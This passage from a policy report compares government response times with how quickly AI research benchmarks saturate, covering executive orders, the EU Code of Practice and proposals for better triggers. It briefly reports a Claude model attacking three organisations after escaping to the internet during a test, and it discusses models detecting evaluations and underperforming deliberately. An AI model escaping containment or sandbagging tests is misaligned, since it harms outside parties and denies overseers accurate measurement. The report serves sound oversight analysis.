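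The reporting duty initially took 90 days, but the government's attempt to make it permanent went more slowly. On 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports on large training runs, including those planned for the next six months. Comments closed a month later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes. By then almost 15 months had passed since the order, and the bureau never issued the final rule.

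Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release powerful models, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. The deadline was 1 August. The framework was to let the government use new models for up to 30 days before their release, according to Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Agencies also had to set up a process for benchmarking the models. The order expressly does not require companies to get a licence or approval before releasing a model.

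Agencies had 60 days to set up tests of AI hacking skills. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, wrote that the public benchmarks for hacking were already saturated and that the process agencies were designing was classified. David Slater, a founder of the security company Armadin, said his firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He has a commercial interest in those agents' abilities, but if he is even roughly right, a test based on the public benchmarks would have been out of date before the deadline.

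The White House announced on Monday 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House met the Saturday deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, notes that it also had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found that the document was still secret.

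The government produced a document by the deadline, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests work or whether any of them concern automated research. Secrecy might keep test questions out of training data, but a threshold can't serve as a public trigger if nobody outside the government can see it.

### The EU's code and its first inquiries

The EU shows a similar difference in speed between writing detailed rules and using existing powers. A Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office began the drafting with a meeting on 30 September 2024. Independent experts led the work, nearly 1,000 people took part, and three drafts followed between November and March. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and just over nine months after drafting began.

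Companies then had 23 days before the duties took effect on 2 August. The code took nine months to write, which is quick for a technical document with so many participants, but it is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, though the Act's duties bind both companies.

The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers of the most powerful models should consider when they look for serious risks, but it sets no benchmark score for that ability. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. By comparison, the public waited 3 to 16 weeks to learn of the laboratory results in 2026.

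The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after they might first have been useful. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic had said that a Claude model attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had made the requests public by 14 October, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

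The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic came at most about ten weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, and within about three months of OpenAI's disclosure. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, about five or six months after the disclosure.

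Opening an investigation doesn't by itself make a company change anything. It could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales, but the European Commission has no record yet of how long that takes under the AI Act. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine in December 2025. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, which could matter more than a fine if AI research were speeding up.

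Those powers may not extend to what happens inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research activities, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers research that a laboratory automates with unreleased models, the Commission could have the power to ask about the models on sale but not about the unreleased ones used for research.

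### How quickly governments test a model

Agencies don't need a new rule to test a model if the developer agrees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models before release. They don't routinely publish the date they get access, so outsiders usually can't work out how long a test took, although three early cases do have useful dates.

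| Model | Available to the public | Government report | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024, US and UK | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024, US and UK | 13 days |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025, US | 40 days |

The institutes tested the first two models before release, so the table shows only how long they took to publish the results. DeepSeek V3.1 is a better guide to how long testing takes. Anyone could download it, so CAISI could have started on the first day, and it took at most 40 days to test V3.1 and two older DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks and publish the results. The one or two weeks METR needs to measure a time horizon suggest that a single test could be faster. These times are for existing tests, and an institute whose tests had saturated would have to build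 new ones first.

In the United States, testing also depends on what companies agree to. CAISI's agreements focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Automated AI research isn't on that list. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, but it later took the announcement down, CIO Dive reports. A laboratory could prevent the government from measuring how well its internal models do research by not offering them for testing.

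### Speed and legal force

The next table groups these routes by how long they take and shows what each can require a company to do. The times for interim rules include at least some of the preparation before filing, not just the period from filing to entry into force.

| Speed | Route | Time in the cases above | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Tests by CAISI or the UK institute | At most 40 days for DeepSeek V3.1 | Nothing; the developer can refuse access |
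| Days or weeks | Guidance | No required waiting period | Only what an existing rule already requires |
| Days or weeks | EU information requests | Up to about 10 weeks after the powers began | Answers, with possible fines for false or missing ones |
| Months | Reporting under the Defense Production Act | 3 months | Information from developers, while the order lasts |
| Months | EU Code of Practice | 9 months | Nothing in itself; the Act's duties bind separately |
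| Months, or over a year | Interim export rules | 13 months for a correction, 18 for a replacement | Licences for chip exports, backed by penalties |
| Years | Ordinary US rules | 2.5 to 4 on average | Any duty that the underlying law allows |
| Years | EU fines | 2 under the Digital Services Act | Up to 3% of yearly sales under the AI Act |

No US agency has clear authority to limit how much of a laboratory's research AI may do. Export controls can reduce the computing power available to foreign companies, and the government can use the Defense Production Act to require American companies to answer questions. But an agency that wanted to stop a laboratory from automating its research, or to make it meet safety conditions first, would probably need a new law before it could start writing the rule.

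## Comparing benchmark lifetimes with government response times

If California had introduced SB 53 on the day CORE-Bench came out, the law would have taken effect about three months before the benchmark saturated. If the state had waited until a model scored 50%, the law would have taken effect about eight months after saturation. Most other AI laws and rules would also have come too late if governments had started work on them at the 50% mark, and the slower ones would have come too late even if work had started when the benchmark was released.

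### Which responses would have finished in time

The table gives the margin in months, before subtracting any reporting delay. A plus sign means the measure would have bound someone before the benchmark saturated. The "release" columns are for a government that starts work when the benchmark comes out, and the "50%" columns are for one that waits until the best score reaches 50%.

On CORE-Bench's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the first model to score above 50% was Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, about four months before the benchmark saturated. The last column uses 7.5 months, the estimate from an S-shaped curve that rises at roughly CORE-Bench's pace.

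| Response, with its length in months | METR's suite, release (11) | CORE-Bench, release (15) | SuperGLUE, release (20) | MMLU, release (39) | CORE-Bench, 50% (4) | S-curve estimate, 50% (7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act reporting (3) | +8 | +12 | +17 | +36 | +1 | +4.5 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal ban (4) | +7 | +11 | +16 | +35 | 0 | +3.5 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI (8) | +3 | +7 | +12 | +31 | −4 | −0.5 |
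| SB 53 (12) | −1 | +3 | +8 | +27 | −8 | −4.5 |
| Correction to the chip export rule (13) | −2 | +2 | +7 | +26 | −9 | −5.5 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duty (16) | −5 | −1 | +4 | +23 | −12 | −8.5 |
| RAISE Act (22) | −11 | −7 | −2 | +17 | −18 | −14.5 |
| Ordinary major US rule, lower average (30) | −19 | −15 | −10 | +9 | −26 | −22.5 |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models (51) | −40 | −36 | −31 | −12 | −47 | −43.5 |

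Only the reporting order has a positive margin in every column, and all it can compel is information. The criminal ban comes close.

The MMLU column overstates how much time governments should plan on having. At the later pace of progress, MMLU would have lasted about 21 months, and the RAISE Act would have come a month too late. The table also makes SB 53 look too fast. Counted from the vetoed SB 1047, it took 23 months, which fits only within MMLU's lifetime. TasteVal's lifetime was zero, so no response would have come in time.

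### An illustrative calculation with uncertain lifetimes

A government can't know in advance whether a benchmark will last 11 months or 39, so it needs odds. The following example is illustrative. It assumes that lifetimes are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 15 months and a spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.6. About two-thirds of benchmarks would then last between 8 and 27 months. The chance that a response finishes before saturation is:

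chance = Φ((ln(median time available) − ln(response time + reporting delay)) / 0.6)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 12-month response that starts at release, with no reporting delay, that value is (ln 15 − ln 12)/0.6, or 0.37, so the chance of finishing before the benchmark saturates is about 0.65. If the government waits for a score of 50%, the median time available falls from 15 months to 7.5, while the spread in this example stays the same.

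| Response | No reporting delay | 2-month delay | 4-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, started at release | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 39 months, started at release | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 12 months, started at a 50% score | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 months, started at a 50% score | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The 39-month response matches the time the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. The delays of two and four months are close to the 8 and 16 weeks that outsiders waited for two of the laboratory results in 2026. A four-month delay affects the three-month response most, because it increases the time needed from three months to seven.

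The assumed lifetimes are close to the observed ones. The six completed lifetimes of 11, 13, 14, 15, 20 and 39 months have a median of 14.5 months and a spread of about 0.45, and a wider spread is reasonable with so few cases. A median of 20 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for general benchmarks, would raise the first row's chance to 0.80 and the second's to 0.13. All these chances assume that the government adopts the measure. If a 12-month bill has an even chance of passing, its chance falls from 0.65 to about 0.32.

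### Acting on a trend

A government could start work before scores reach a set threshold, when the trend points to saturation in a year. At CORE-Bench's pace, the best score rises from 21% to 90% in about 12 months, so a 12-month response would have to start at 21%. With a four-month reporting delay, it would have to start at 8%. The best system already scored about 20% when CORE-Bench was released, so a government would have had to act at release, before there were enough scores to show a trend.

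*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes watching the overall pace of AI progress by choosing a measure of progress, establishing its baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. Anthropic's safety policy already uses a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research could plausibly be the cause.

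Such a trigger can't saturate when one benchmark does, and it measures something much closer to the target event. But it goes off late, because a break in the trend appears only once research has sped up, and confirming the break takes more time. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026, 13 months later. A government with the same data could have looked sooner, but by Ho and colleagues' method it would still have needed two or three months to detect a doubling. A trend trigger is therefore best used to activate measures that are already prepared rather than to start drafting a law.

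### Successor benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually make a harder one, a pattern that Nadgir and colleagues call retire-and-replace. MMLU was followed by MMLU-Pro, and the first ARC-AGI by two more versions. Research-automation benchmarks have successors too. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a new set of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents have 12 hours and H100 chips to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

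A successor benchmark can help a government that has already started its response. In the illustrative example, suppose a second benchmark comes out the day the first saturates and its lifetime follows the same distribution. The chance of finishing a 39-month response before the second benchmark saturates is about 0.34, compared with 0.06 before the first does.

That is probably optimistic. METR's expanded suite was nearly saturated within about three weeks, and agents also saturated the CORE-Bench tasks from new fields. Successors that keep the old design tend to be short-lived, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A legal rule that names a score on one benchmark also needs a new threshold for the next. Above all, a new benchmark lets officials keep monitoring progress but doesn't postpone the target event.

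Some benchmarks may not need replacing. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of the saturation came from the scoring. Most of these benchmarks score each run only as pass or fail. The top ten models on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, have different contest scores, but they tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. When Hu reran Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the quantity that its tests discard.

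Some of the measured lifetimes would therefore have been longer with graded scores. That matters a lot to a company choosing between models, but less to a government, which mainly needs to know how good the best one is. If half of all runs already beat the median human, finer scoring can show by how much, but it is too late to warn the government that models are about to catch up.

### Using a different deadline

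*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* stresses that benchmarks often saturate before models have mastered the task, so a law that comes after saturation may still come before anything dangerous happens. The table below uses CORE-Bench's dates to show how much this could matter. It replaces saturation with other possible deadlines and names the slowest response from the first table that would have finished before each one.

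| Deadline | Months from release | Months from the 50% score | Slowest response in time, from release | Slowest response in time, from the 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress begins at Anthropic, October 2025 | 13 | 2 | SB 53 | None |
| CORE-Bench saturates, December 2025 | 15 | 4 | Export rule correction | Reporting order |
| Anthropic's models have plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, July 2026 | 22 | 11 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duty | Digital Omnibus |
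| AI completes whole research projects alone, not yet by December 2026 | More than 27 | More than 16 | At least the RAISE Act | At least the TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duty |

The objection to using saturation as the deadline is sound, but a better deadline could be earlier or later. If the deadline is the start of Anthropic's faster progress, even the reporting order would have come too late if the government had started work on it at the 50% trigger. If the deadline is the automation of whole projects, a government that waited for the trigger could have passed a law like SB 53 in time.

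### The case for more time

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI's effects depend less on what it can do than on how fast people and organisations change. They announced a research organisation, STABL, to study the obstacles between AI's capabilities and its effects. They call AI transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly. But promising drugs found by a model still have to go through clinical trials, which take years, and someone has to redesign the trials before patients benefit. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), classes AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative but still "normal" technology.

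Kapoor and colleagues are also sceptical that benchmarks show how close AI is to automating research. Most such benchmarks use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the researchers see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests, frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them.

If they are right, governments have the benchmark's lifetime plus the time the effects take to spread. An extra year would extend CORE-Bench's 15 months to 27, which is long enough for the RAISE Act. This way of counting seems reasonable for rules about hospitals, schools or employers.

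The slow spread of AI through society gives governments more time to deal with its wider effects, but little extra time to regulate automated research, which takes place inside the company that builds the AI. The company's researchers can start using a better model without waiting for a clinical trial or a new customer. Some harms also occur before institutions adapt, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

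Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform and stronger resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Neither requires governments to wait for a benchmark to reach a particular score. The researchers also take self-improving AI seriously enough to want early warnings of it.

### The case for less time

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, by contrast expects research that speeds itself up to leave governments less time than past benchmark lifetimes suggest. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI.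 They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecast uses several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Its main evidence is the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Method | Forecast | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | 2 |
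| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | 7 or 9 |
| Extending the growth in AI's contribution per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 | 7 or 12 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 | About 10 to 12 |
| Extending the speed-up that researchers report in their own work | Mid-2028 | About 18 |

A bill introduced in December 2026 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in December 2027, later than most of these dates. If it followed the RAISE Act's schedule, it would take effect in October 2028, after all of them. The methods' dates differ by up to 16 months, which is a reason not to rely on any one method, particularly as they share much of the same evidence. The method with the latest date also leaves out any further acceleration from automation.

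The group has erred in both directions within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's 2025 scenario, an estimate later revised to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the group's forecasts had hardly moved and its members felt somewhat more confident in them. Yet even the most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7 times by November. Other forecasters also disagree widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

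In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have reacted too strongly to METR's findings. He argues that automating AI research need not lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything, because other fields may lack the necessary data. That may be true, but it gives governments no extra time before the target event, the automation of AI research.

Tadepalli's objections to the 1.7 figure are more relevant. METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that growth rate would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast. One explanation of METR's result also requires AI to make Anthropic's staff seven times as fast. Tadepalli doubts this, because the company should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's staff survey implies a staff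 speedup nearer 1.3 times, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, the survey compared the best models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

Even if extra computing power explains much of the speed-up, benchmarks saturate just as early. The cause matters mainly for whether the speed-up will continue, since a company can't keep raising its spending on experiments indefinitely, while automated research could keep accelerating.

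The forecasts also depend on AI developers not slowing down. Around the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI joined the call for a slower pace but gave no specifics. A longer delay could invalidate the 2027 dates, but 14 days is shorter than any ordinary government response in the first table.

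### What holds under both views

In the illustrative example for the slower view, the effects a government wants to prevent come 12 months after saturation. The example for the faster view uses the earlier figures for a pace that doubles every year, which are a median lifetime of 10.8 months, with 4.6 months left after a 50% score. All the odds in the table include a two-month reporting delay.

| Response | Effects come a year later | Original example | Progress accelerates |
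|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, started at release | Over 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 39 months, started at release | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12 months, started at a 50% score | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 3 months, started at a 50% score | Over 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

A response as slow as the AI Act will probably be late under either view, even if it starts on the day the benchmark is released. A government that waits for a trigger should have a measure it can put in force within about three months, though under the faster view even that measure is slightly more likely to fail than succeed. Starting at release improves the odds that a law taking 12 months will be in time by a factor of about ten if progress accelerates, but hardly changes them if the effects come a year later.

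The two views differ most for a government that waits for a 50% score and then spends a year passing a law. Its chance of finishing in time is 0.99 under one view and 0.03 under the other. Officials may have to choose before they find out which view is right, because no real-time indicators give early warning of rapid gains in capability, as Sarma and colleagues noted in April 2026.

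## Ways to lengthen the warning or shorten the response

In the illustrative example, a government that waits for a 50% score and then takes a year to pass a law has a 15% chance of finishing before the benchmark saturates. The table changes one part of that example at a time. The reporting delay is two months and scores rise by 3.5 logits a year, except where a row gives a different value.

| Change | Chance of finishing in time |
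|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Models start at 1% on the benchmark instead of 10% | 0.15 |
| The reporting delay falls from two months to one | 0.18 |
| The trigger is a score of 20% instead of 50% | 0.41 |
| The score curve is half as steep | 0.55 |
| The response takes 3 months instead of 12 | 0.75 |
| A 20% trigger, a one-month delay and a 3-month response together | 0.97 |

Preparing the response in advance helps most. Changes to the benchmark can also help, but some of them make its result weaker evidence.

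### Harder tasks and a wider range of difficulty

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends tasks on which the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at release. It cites Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who would write questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. On the S-curve, models take 15 months to reach 90% if they start at 10%, 23 months if they start at 1% and 31 months if they start at 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in the starting score therefore adds about eight months.

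Those months help only a government that starts work when the benchmark is released. If it waits until models score 50%, the climb to 90% takes just as long however low they began. A benchmark on which every model scores zero also provides little information. In Esposito and Zhang's model (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026), a test question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of current AI models, and they all fail a question that is much harder.

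Mixing easy and hard tasks avoids this problem and also adds time after the trigger, because the score rises more gradually. If the curve is half as steep, the climb from 50% to 90% takes 15 months instead of 7.5. But each month of progress moves the score only half as far, so the benchmark needs about four times as many tasks to measure that progress as precisely.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, covers a wide range of difficulty with a single kind of task. An agent receives a program's documentation and a working copy, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The original could be anything from a ten-line utility to a project with millions of lines. MirrorCode's developer, Tom Adamczewski, said on an Epoch AI podcast that he had expected it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest program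 they could definitely reproduce had about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. The models had not finished the largest programs, of about 100,000 lines, though he thought they probably could with a bigger budget.

### Graded scores

To replace pass-or-fail scoring, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, propose a graded score that can rise above the human expert's result:

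score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline), limited to between 0 and 3

The baseline is a weak solution and the reference is a strong human one. Suppose an expert made a program four times as fast. A model that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. The last two models would get the same result if the test were pass-or-fail at the expert's level. The upper limit on scores stops one unusual task from dominating the average.

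If models improve their results by the same factor every month, the graded score rises by the same amount each month, so going from 1 to 3 takes twice as long as going from 0 to 1. Graded scoring could therefore at most triple a task's useful life. Physical limits will often end that useful life sooner, since no program can run in zero time.

Graded scoring works well on ALE-Bench's programming contests. It separates the top ten models into three groups, whereas pass-or-fail scoring leaves them tied. Raising the pass mark is a poor substitute. When Dong and colleagues set it at the contest winner's result, the newer models split into two groups, but 89% of the earlier ones scored zero on every contest. Officials who watched only that pass mark would have missed most of the earlier progress.

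Research benchmarks gain much less from graded scoring. On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the top models, and grading blurred the differences because results in Kaggle contests vary widely. On METR's tasks, only 3.7% of runs beat the reference, so there was little performance above it to measure. Many tasks have nothing to grade. Dong and colleagues found a measurable quantity behind the test in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and in none of a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench and TasteVal already use continuous scores. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how agents manage their running time, notes that PaperBench gives partial credit and has no pass mark. However, PaperBench scores cannot exceed 1.

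The same results give a minimum lifetime for MLE-bench. Its saturation index was 0.10, far below the threshold of 0.7, so it was still separating models in November 2026, 25 months after its release. But the published runs may not include the newest models.

Graded scores would be most useful to governments for setting a trigger above the expert's level. Models beat the experts on TasteVal while they were still failing at complete research projects, so matching an expert may be too early a signal for a costly measure. A government could instead wait for a graded score of 2, but it would have to specify which score it meant. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, reports both a pass rate and the average margin over a human reference, and the two can diverge. A run passes only if it satisfies every metric, so an agent can beat the human's final score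 and still fail.

### New formats and their cost

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can solve in a few hours and models can't. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of these features.

| Part given up | What replaces it | Example |
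|---|---|---|
| Text only | Tasks with images | Matching labelled furniture parts to steps in the manual, where top models scored about 40% |
| Short tasks | Very long projects | Writing a compiler as efficient as the ones programmers use |
| Easy grading | Work that people already judge | Solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the official judges graded |
| Tasks that experts can do | Unsolved or open-ended problems | Open problems in mathematics; refining a model as well as possible, in PostTrainBench |

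None of these guarantees that a benchmark will take long to saturate. Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of keeping track of information across very long texts, while earlier models had scored below 40%. PostTrainBench looks more promising for measuring research automation because its task is part of AI research and models can keep improving on it after they match people.

Human judges could assess the parts of research that automatic tests miss. Epoch AI suggests using existing contests and reviews, such as best-paper awards at machine-learning conferences. Most conferences give their awards only once a year, which is a problem for governments. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold between one award and the next. A standing panel of reviewers would be faster but would need funding.

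Long tasks are expensive even when a program can grade them, because the expert baseline takes so much work. For a suite of 30 tasks that each take an expert 200 hours, two successful attempts at each task would take 12,000 hours, or $1.2 million at $100 an hour, before counting failed attempts. Each attempt would also take at least five working weeks. MirrorCode avoided most of this expense by guessing how long people would need, which makes its results harder to interpret.

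Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of hard questions will rise faster and faster, because fewer people can write them as models improve. They expect private benchmark makers to spend too little, since most of the benefit goes to others, and recommend public funding. Their evidence that experts are scarce comes from a single platform, micro1, so the wider market may differ. On the podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggested comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue. By that standard, even a benchmark costing several million dollars is cheap.

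### Refreshing tasks and commissioning a successor

New tasks of the same difficulty protect a benchmark against leaked answers, but not against better models. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping a changing pool of questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. The direct evidence that secrecy delays saturation is weak, because *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* had only four private benchmarks to compare.

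Automation could make new tasks cheaper to produce. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds agent benchmarks and rejects bad ones. It rejected one set of coding tasks as trivial because models passed between 91% and 95% of them. But changing the AI model used as the grader changed the scores, though not the ranking. *Benchmark Factory* concludes that anyone who changes the grader must also reset the threshold.

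PaperBench's published results were graded by OpenAI's o3-mini, while *AgentTime* used GPT-6 Luna for its final results. A legal trigger that named a PaperBench score without naming the grader would leave room for dispute about whether a model had reached it.

A successor benchmark also needs a link to the old scale. Dong and colleagues propose freezing the baseline and reference results and recording their date, so that different versions can share a scale. In a test that treated harder ALE-Bench tasks as a new version, rerunning three reference agents came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of rerunning every old model. Laboratories rarely maintain this continuity. Across 57 reports on flagship models from seven laboratories, only about a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous flagship.

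Models also improve while a successor benchmark is being built. If building it takes six months, scores on its tasks that start at 10% will reach 39% by release, or 79% if progress is twice as fast as in the example. To have the successor ready when the best score on the old benchmark reaches 90%, a government should commission it by the time that score reaches 61%, or 21% at the faster pace.

Burnham would address this problem by publishing a few of the harder tasks early and dropping the project if models solve them. He considers even a benchmark that is saturated on release useful, because it replaces a vague impression of what models can do with a measurement. But that measurement comes too late for a government waiting for a trigger to act.

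### Lower triggers and false alarms

Lowering the trigger from 50% to 20% adds almost five months of remaining time, but it also makes false alarms more likely, including some due to chance. On a benchmark with 45 tasks, the size of CORE-Bench Hard, a model needs five correct answers to reach 10%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would get at least five right about 7% of the time. If developers release ten such models, the chance that at least one sets off a 10% trigger is about 50%. Requiring the model to repeat the result on 45 new tasks reduces that chance to about 5%, but takes perhaps a few weeks.

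A trigger can also go off because of a real improvement that turns out not to matter. How many such alarms a government should accept depends on what it does in response. Acting makes sense when:

chance of the event × harm that acting now would prevent > cost of acting

Suppose a reporting duty costs companies $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in harm if research became automated. A 1% chance of automation is enough to justify it. If pausing a training run costs $10 billion and would prevent $50 billion in harm, the chance has to exceed 20%. Nobody can estimate these amounts precisely, but a low trigger suits cheap, reversible measures such as reporting and testing. Repeated alarms may still wear down public trust, and companies will object to paying for precautions that seem unnecessary.

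Requiring two indicators to agree before acting reduces false alarms but misses more real events. Suppose each indicator detects the event 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a government requires both, false alarms fall to 4%, but detection falls to 64%. If either is enough, detection rises to 96% and false alarms to 36%. Two benchmarks of coding ability would help much less because their errors are probably related.

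Deliberate underperformance causes the opposite error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) reports that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which it raises as a problem for tests of misbehaviour. This could also distort tests of ability. A company that wants to avoid regulation could also lower its model's score by testing it with a weak harness. Officials can partly protect themselves by letting a high score trigger the response but not letting a low score rule it out. They would then need evidence of what the company uses its models for.

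### Measures of automation inside companies

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Some are test results, but most record how a company works, so models can't saturate them by solving all the tasks. The table describes six of these.

| Measure | What would suggest automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
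| Use of computing power | A larger share for the company's own agents | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Computing's share of research spending | A rising share | Chip prices and larger training runs also raise it |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do the last difficult task |
| Permissions for AI | More actions without human approval | Written rules may not match practice |
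| AI's role in major decisions | Managers adopt its recommendations largely unchanged | Staff have to judge how much it mattered |

Computing's share of spending is the easiest of these to calculate, but it can mislead. If a company spends $6 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing and chip prices rise by 20%, the share goes from 60% to 64% without any automation.

More direct information would mainly shorten the reporting delay. Companies already track their computing and spending closely. If they had to report each month's figures within two weeks of the month's end, the government's information would be two to about six weeks old. By comparison, the public waited 16 weeks to learn that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. For a three-month response that starts at a 50% score, cutting the reporting delay from four months to one raises the chance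 of finishing in time from 0.55 to 0.85.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 14 measures show automation only after it has happened. Research could also be almost fully automated while one remaining human task held back progress. Automating that task might then speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the figures.

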